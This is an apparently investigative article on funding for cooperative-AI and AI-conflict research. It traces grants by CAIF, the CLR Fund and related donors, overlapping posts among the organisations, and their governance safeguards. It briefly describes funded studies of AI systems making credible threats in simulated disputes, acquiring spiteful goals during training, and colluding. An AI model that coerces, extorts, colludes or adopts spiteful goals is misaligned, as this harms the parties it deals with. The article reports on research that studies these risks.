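Sophia Hatz, an associate professor in Uppsala University's Department of Peace and Conflict Research, received the Uppsala grant of 639,830 kronor, about $64,000, to develop practical measures of how well AI systems can coerce others and to model the risks at different levels of ability. One could, for example, put a language model into a simulated dispute and record how often the other side believes its threats.

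The project starts from Clifton's worry that whatever makes promises credible also makes threats credible. A test would therefore have to distinguish a model that is good at keeping agreements from one that is good at extortion, although both might score highly on credibility. A good test could also help a developer build a more coercive model, since developers can train a system to do well on whatever they can measure.

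This grant fits both accounts. It funds work on almost exactly the question that led the donors to AI conflict, the money was theirs, and it was the first grant in CAIF's new track for early-career researchers. But scholars of war were studying coercion long before CLR existed, and Hatz also leads a working group on international AI governance at a centre for nuclear disarmament. CAIF's summary lists misuse and harm to society as the dangers and doesn't mention suffering. The money most likely led Hatz, who already had the right training, to apply it to AI systems sooner than she otherwise would have. That would be real influence from a grant that made up about 2 per cent of CAIF's listed total.

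#### Influence on European rules

CAIF also had some influence outside universities. In 2024 it joined the drafting of the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act and submitted an abbreviated draft of its report on multi-agent risks. By CAIF's own account, later versions of the code included most of its suggested additions to the list of risks. Clifton and Oesterheld were among the report's many co-authors, so ideas from the circle may have reached European regulators this way, although the report covers collusion and market crashes as well as conflict.

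### People with posts in several organisations

The table lists people who have held posts in at least two of the five organisations, based on registers, accounts, grant lists and the organisations' own pages. It leaves out many ordinary staff, and people who held posts only at the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF).

| Person | CLR | CLR Fund | Basel foundation | CAIF | FOCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
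| Ruairi Donnelly | Chair of the board around the end of 2022 | | Co-founder; president in 2021 | Trustee from 2021 to 6 June 2025 | |
| Jesse Clifton | Researcher by 2020; had a research group in 2023 | | Grantmaking officer by late 2025 | Trustee since 6 June 2025 | |
| Jonas Vollmer | Trustee in December 2021 | Manager from 2018 to mid-2021 | Board member in 2021 | | |
| Stefan Torges | Trustee in December 2021 | Manager since mid-2021 | | | |
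| Tobias Baumann | Trustee in December 2021 | Manager since 2021 or 2022 | | | |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | Trustee in December 2021 | Manager from 2021 or 2022 until at least November 2022 | | | |
| Vincent Conitzer | | | | Adviser in late 2025 | Head since the lab began |

The dates for the fund's managers come from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which names the managers responsible for each grant. Oesterheld, who once worked for CLR's predecessor, also belongs in the table if he moved to FOCAL, as the fund's managers expected in 2021.

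Most of the overlap is between CLR, its fund and the Basel foundation. CAIF has drawn more of its people from elsewhere. Of the six trustees and seven advisers it listed in late 2025, five had posts at Google DeepMind and only Clifton worked for the foundation. By that measure, DeepMind researchers were better placed than the donors to influence CAIF, although the donors supplied 99 per cent of its income.

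Three of the seven advisers have also received grants from the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF). Conitzer, Foerster and Natasha Jaques, who shares the Washington and Berkeley grant with Sergey Levine, lead projects worth about $1.17 million, or 32 per cent of the listed total. All three grants began by 2023. CAIF wrote in its report for that year that some leading researchers would take on official advisory roles in 2024, so these three were probably grantees before they were advisers.

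CAIF's £74,344 grant to CLR pays for Mia Taylor to study how AI systems might acquire goals such as spite, where an agent wants another to do badly even if it harms itself in the process. She is testing whether a model trained on more examples of such behaviour is more likely to adopt the goal during later reinforcement learning. The subject fits CAIF's mission well, and few other groups would be as keen to study it.

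The grant also means that some of Macroscopic's money reached CLR through CAIF. Under the 2024 rules, a grant of this size needed the trustees' approval. CAIF announced it on 21 July 2025, about six weeks after Clifton, a former CLR researcher, replaced Donnelly, a former chair of CLR's board, as a trustee. It is unclear which of them was a trustee when the board decided, or whether he took part in the decision.

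### Other funders between 2019 and 2022

The donors' money would have made less difference if many others had been willing to fund this research. The table compares the traceable grants from 2019 to 2022.

| Funder | Recipient or subject | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| CLR Fund | AI conflict, cooperation and decision theory | $853,000, counted by date of first payment |
| CERR | FOCAL | $3,000,000, promised in September 2021 |
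| CAIF | Its first grants | About $330,000, awarded by the end of 2022 |
| Open Philanthropy | EAF, which then housed CLR | $1,000,000, from July 2019 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | CLR | $1,218,000, in late 2021 |
| Founders Pledge, probably for Jaan Tallinn | FOCAL | $1,000,000, date unclear |

The circle's funders account for about $4.2 million and outsiders for $3.2 million, or 43 per cent of the total. The circle's true share was probably larger, because the table omits whatever CERR gave CLR directly. The table also leaves out DeepMind's salaries, university budgets and public research grants. DeepMind may have been the largest funder of general cooperative AI in these years, but it is unclear how much it spent.

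CAIF had awarded only about $330,000 by the end of 2022, although people were already talking about its $15 million. The much smaller CLR Fund had given more than twice as much for AI conflict and cooperation. CAIF's grants therefore can't explain much of the field's growth before 2023, though the promise of $15 million may have encouraged researchers to enter the field.

The outside grants in the table all went to organisations that the circle had founded or helped to set up. Tallinn could support CLR because it already existed, and even then Open Philanthropy was ambivalent about it. Without the suffering-focused donors, some of this outside money might have gone to other AI safety research, but probably very little would have gone to work on threats between AI systems.

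For general cooperation research, the donors were easier to replace. CAIF asks whether work is "likely to be done anyway" before funding it, yet its largest grants went to professors at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, Washington and Berkeley, who have many other places to apply. One of its grantees, Michael Wellman at Michigan, had received money from the Future of Life Institute, another funder of AI safety work, before the CLR Fund supported him in 2021. Some of these projects would probably have gone ahead in some form without these donors, though professors who can find money elsewhere can't necessarily find it for the same project.

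Google DeepMind and the British agency ARIA, both partners in the 2026 call from the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), had each published their own case for studying interacting agents, so they would probably have paid for some of this work without the donors. If so, the donors sped up the general field by perhaps a few years. But CAIF's own report on multi-agent risks also inspired the call, so the donors' money may have led to some of the partners' interest.

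It may be too early to say how much that lead mattered. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (2025) says many of the foundation's projects were unfinished and their long-term impact was still hard to judge.

### Concentrated funding and its safeguards

Simon Knutsson complained that a funder was influencing what researchers wrote through the 2019 communication guidelines. The same complaint applies to a field with one dominant donor, even without written guidelines. The Basel foundation supplied nearly all of CAIF's income and 78 per cent of FOCAL's known gifts. A researcher who hopes for a second grant can work out what the donor would like to read, and may decide against publishing an argument that AI conflict is unlikely.

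The defence is that a neglected subject always begins with very few funders. A rule against dominant donors would have left CAIF with almost no money until 2026. A similar defence applies to the overlapping posts, because in 2021 very few people could judge proposals on AI bargaining, and most of them knew each other.

The CLR Fund's main safeguard is its ban on grants to CLR. CAIF relies on several stages of review:

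- Its staff assess an application first.
- Outside researchers then review it, mostly as unpaid volunteers.
- A grantmaking committee that includes external advisers recommends whether to fund it.
- The trustees make the final decision on larger grants, and CAIF's two directors decided on the smaller ones under the 2024 rules.

CAIF has told the Charity Commission that it has a conflict of interest policy, according to the commission's *Governance COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*. CAIF's auditors also look for undisclosed dealings with related parties. Their audit for 2024 came too early to cover the grant to CLR, which should appear in the 2025 accounts.

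CAIF planned to recruit new trustees in 2024, but the first did not join until May 2025, almost four years after the founders took up their posts. It had no process for training trustees in 2023 or 2024, though it promised to have one before new members arrived. Recruiting and training trustees matters more at CAIF than at a charity with many donors, because the trustees are the main check on its only large donor.

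These safeguards are designed for decisions about single grants, where a trustee can leave the room when a former colleague's application comes up. Standing aside is much harder when the board sets CAIF's overall direction. That decision influences the research areas in the next call and what hundreds of applicants propose to study.
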